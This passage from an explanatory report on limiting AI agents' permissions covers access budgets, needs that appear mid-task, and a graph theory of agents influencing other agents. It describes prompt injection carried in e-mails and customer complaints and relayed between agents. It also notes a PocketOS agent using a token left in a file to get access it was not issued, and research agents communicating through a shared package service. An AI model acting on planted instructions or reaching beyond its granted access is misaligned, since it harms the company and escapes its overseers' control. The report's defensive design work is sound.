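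Enforcement provides a guarantee that holds however the agent behaves. Over any period,

extra access held × time ≤ budget at the start + refills + top-ups from the owner.

If it starts with a full budget and gets no top-ups, the GitHub agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour. That is enough for 15 extra read permissions at the basic rate, or five at the highest multiplier.

The guarantee fails if the agent can get access another way. The program can withdraw only the credentials it issued, and the PocketOS agent used a token left in a file. The rule that protects private code would also block an honest request to move a private program into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception.

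The system suggests that the owner add to the baseline any permission an agent keeps leasing, and remove any baseline permission that goes unused. This resembles Barrett and colleagues' advice about repeated overrides. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate, which is how bank employees came to hold hundreds of entitlements.

### Needs that appear halfway through

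The text of a task often doesn't show which permissions the agent will need. In the Progent example, the user's request mentioned only Alice's e-mail, and the need for Slack became clear only when the agent read the message. Noyan's classifier sees only the original request, so it would have to guess or leave the agent to ask for more permissions. An attacker's instructions, like the legitimate ones, arrive inside material that the agent reads.

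*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes the cautious side of this dilemma. Its system for coding agents sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads anything in the repository, so text planted there can't raise the limit. The drawback is that the agent also has to stop or ask when the project's legitimate instructions say that a repair requires changing a file outside the limit. Progent allows permissions to expand in such cases and depends on the approver to tell legitimate instructions from planted ones.

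Reading only the user's request isn't completely safe, because users paste other text into their requests. A manager might paste in a supplier's e-mail and ask the agent to deal with it. If the e-mail says the agent should check the customer database, a classifier may treat this as part of the job. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker influenced the task description. All 600 test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment didn't measure how often that would happen. The department limits would still apply, but they remove much less access.

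### Agents that act through other agents

An agent with narrow permissions may also be able to bring about more than those permissions let it do directly. For example, an agent with no access to salaries might be able to approve another agent's request to read them. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this kind of influence. Under "least autonomy", a company would also count the permissions of every other agent that the agent under review could influence.

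Parisel represents the agents as points on a graph. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The pair gets an arrow only if its combined permissions span parts of the company's systems that are distant or sensitive enough to meet a threshold the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

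Suppose a support agent can read customers' messages and write repair tickets, and a maintenance agent can read the tickets and change the live database. Each has only the permissions its job requires. But a customer could hide an instruction in a complaint, the support agent could copy it into a ticket, and the maintenance agent could carry it out. The support agent's effective autonomy therefore includes changing the database, even though it has no permission to do so.

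OpenAI's research agents had this kind of connection through the shared package service. Reviewers who looked at one agent at a time might have approved its access to the service as necessary for its work, and missed that this access let the agents communicate.

Parisel's theory is a way to find risks at the design stage, and its worked example is hypothetical. An arrow means that one agent could influence another, but the second agent might not obey. In a company where every agent can post to the same chat system, a low threshold would connect almost all of them, while a high one might miss the dangerous pair. The company could remove arrows by giving agents separate queues or by requiring a person to approve what passes between them. Requiring approval would make the support agent's tickets wait for someone to read them, a delay the company had hoped to avoid by using agents.
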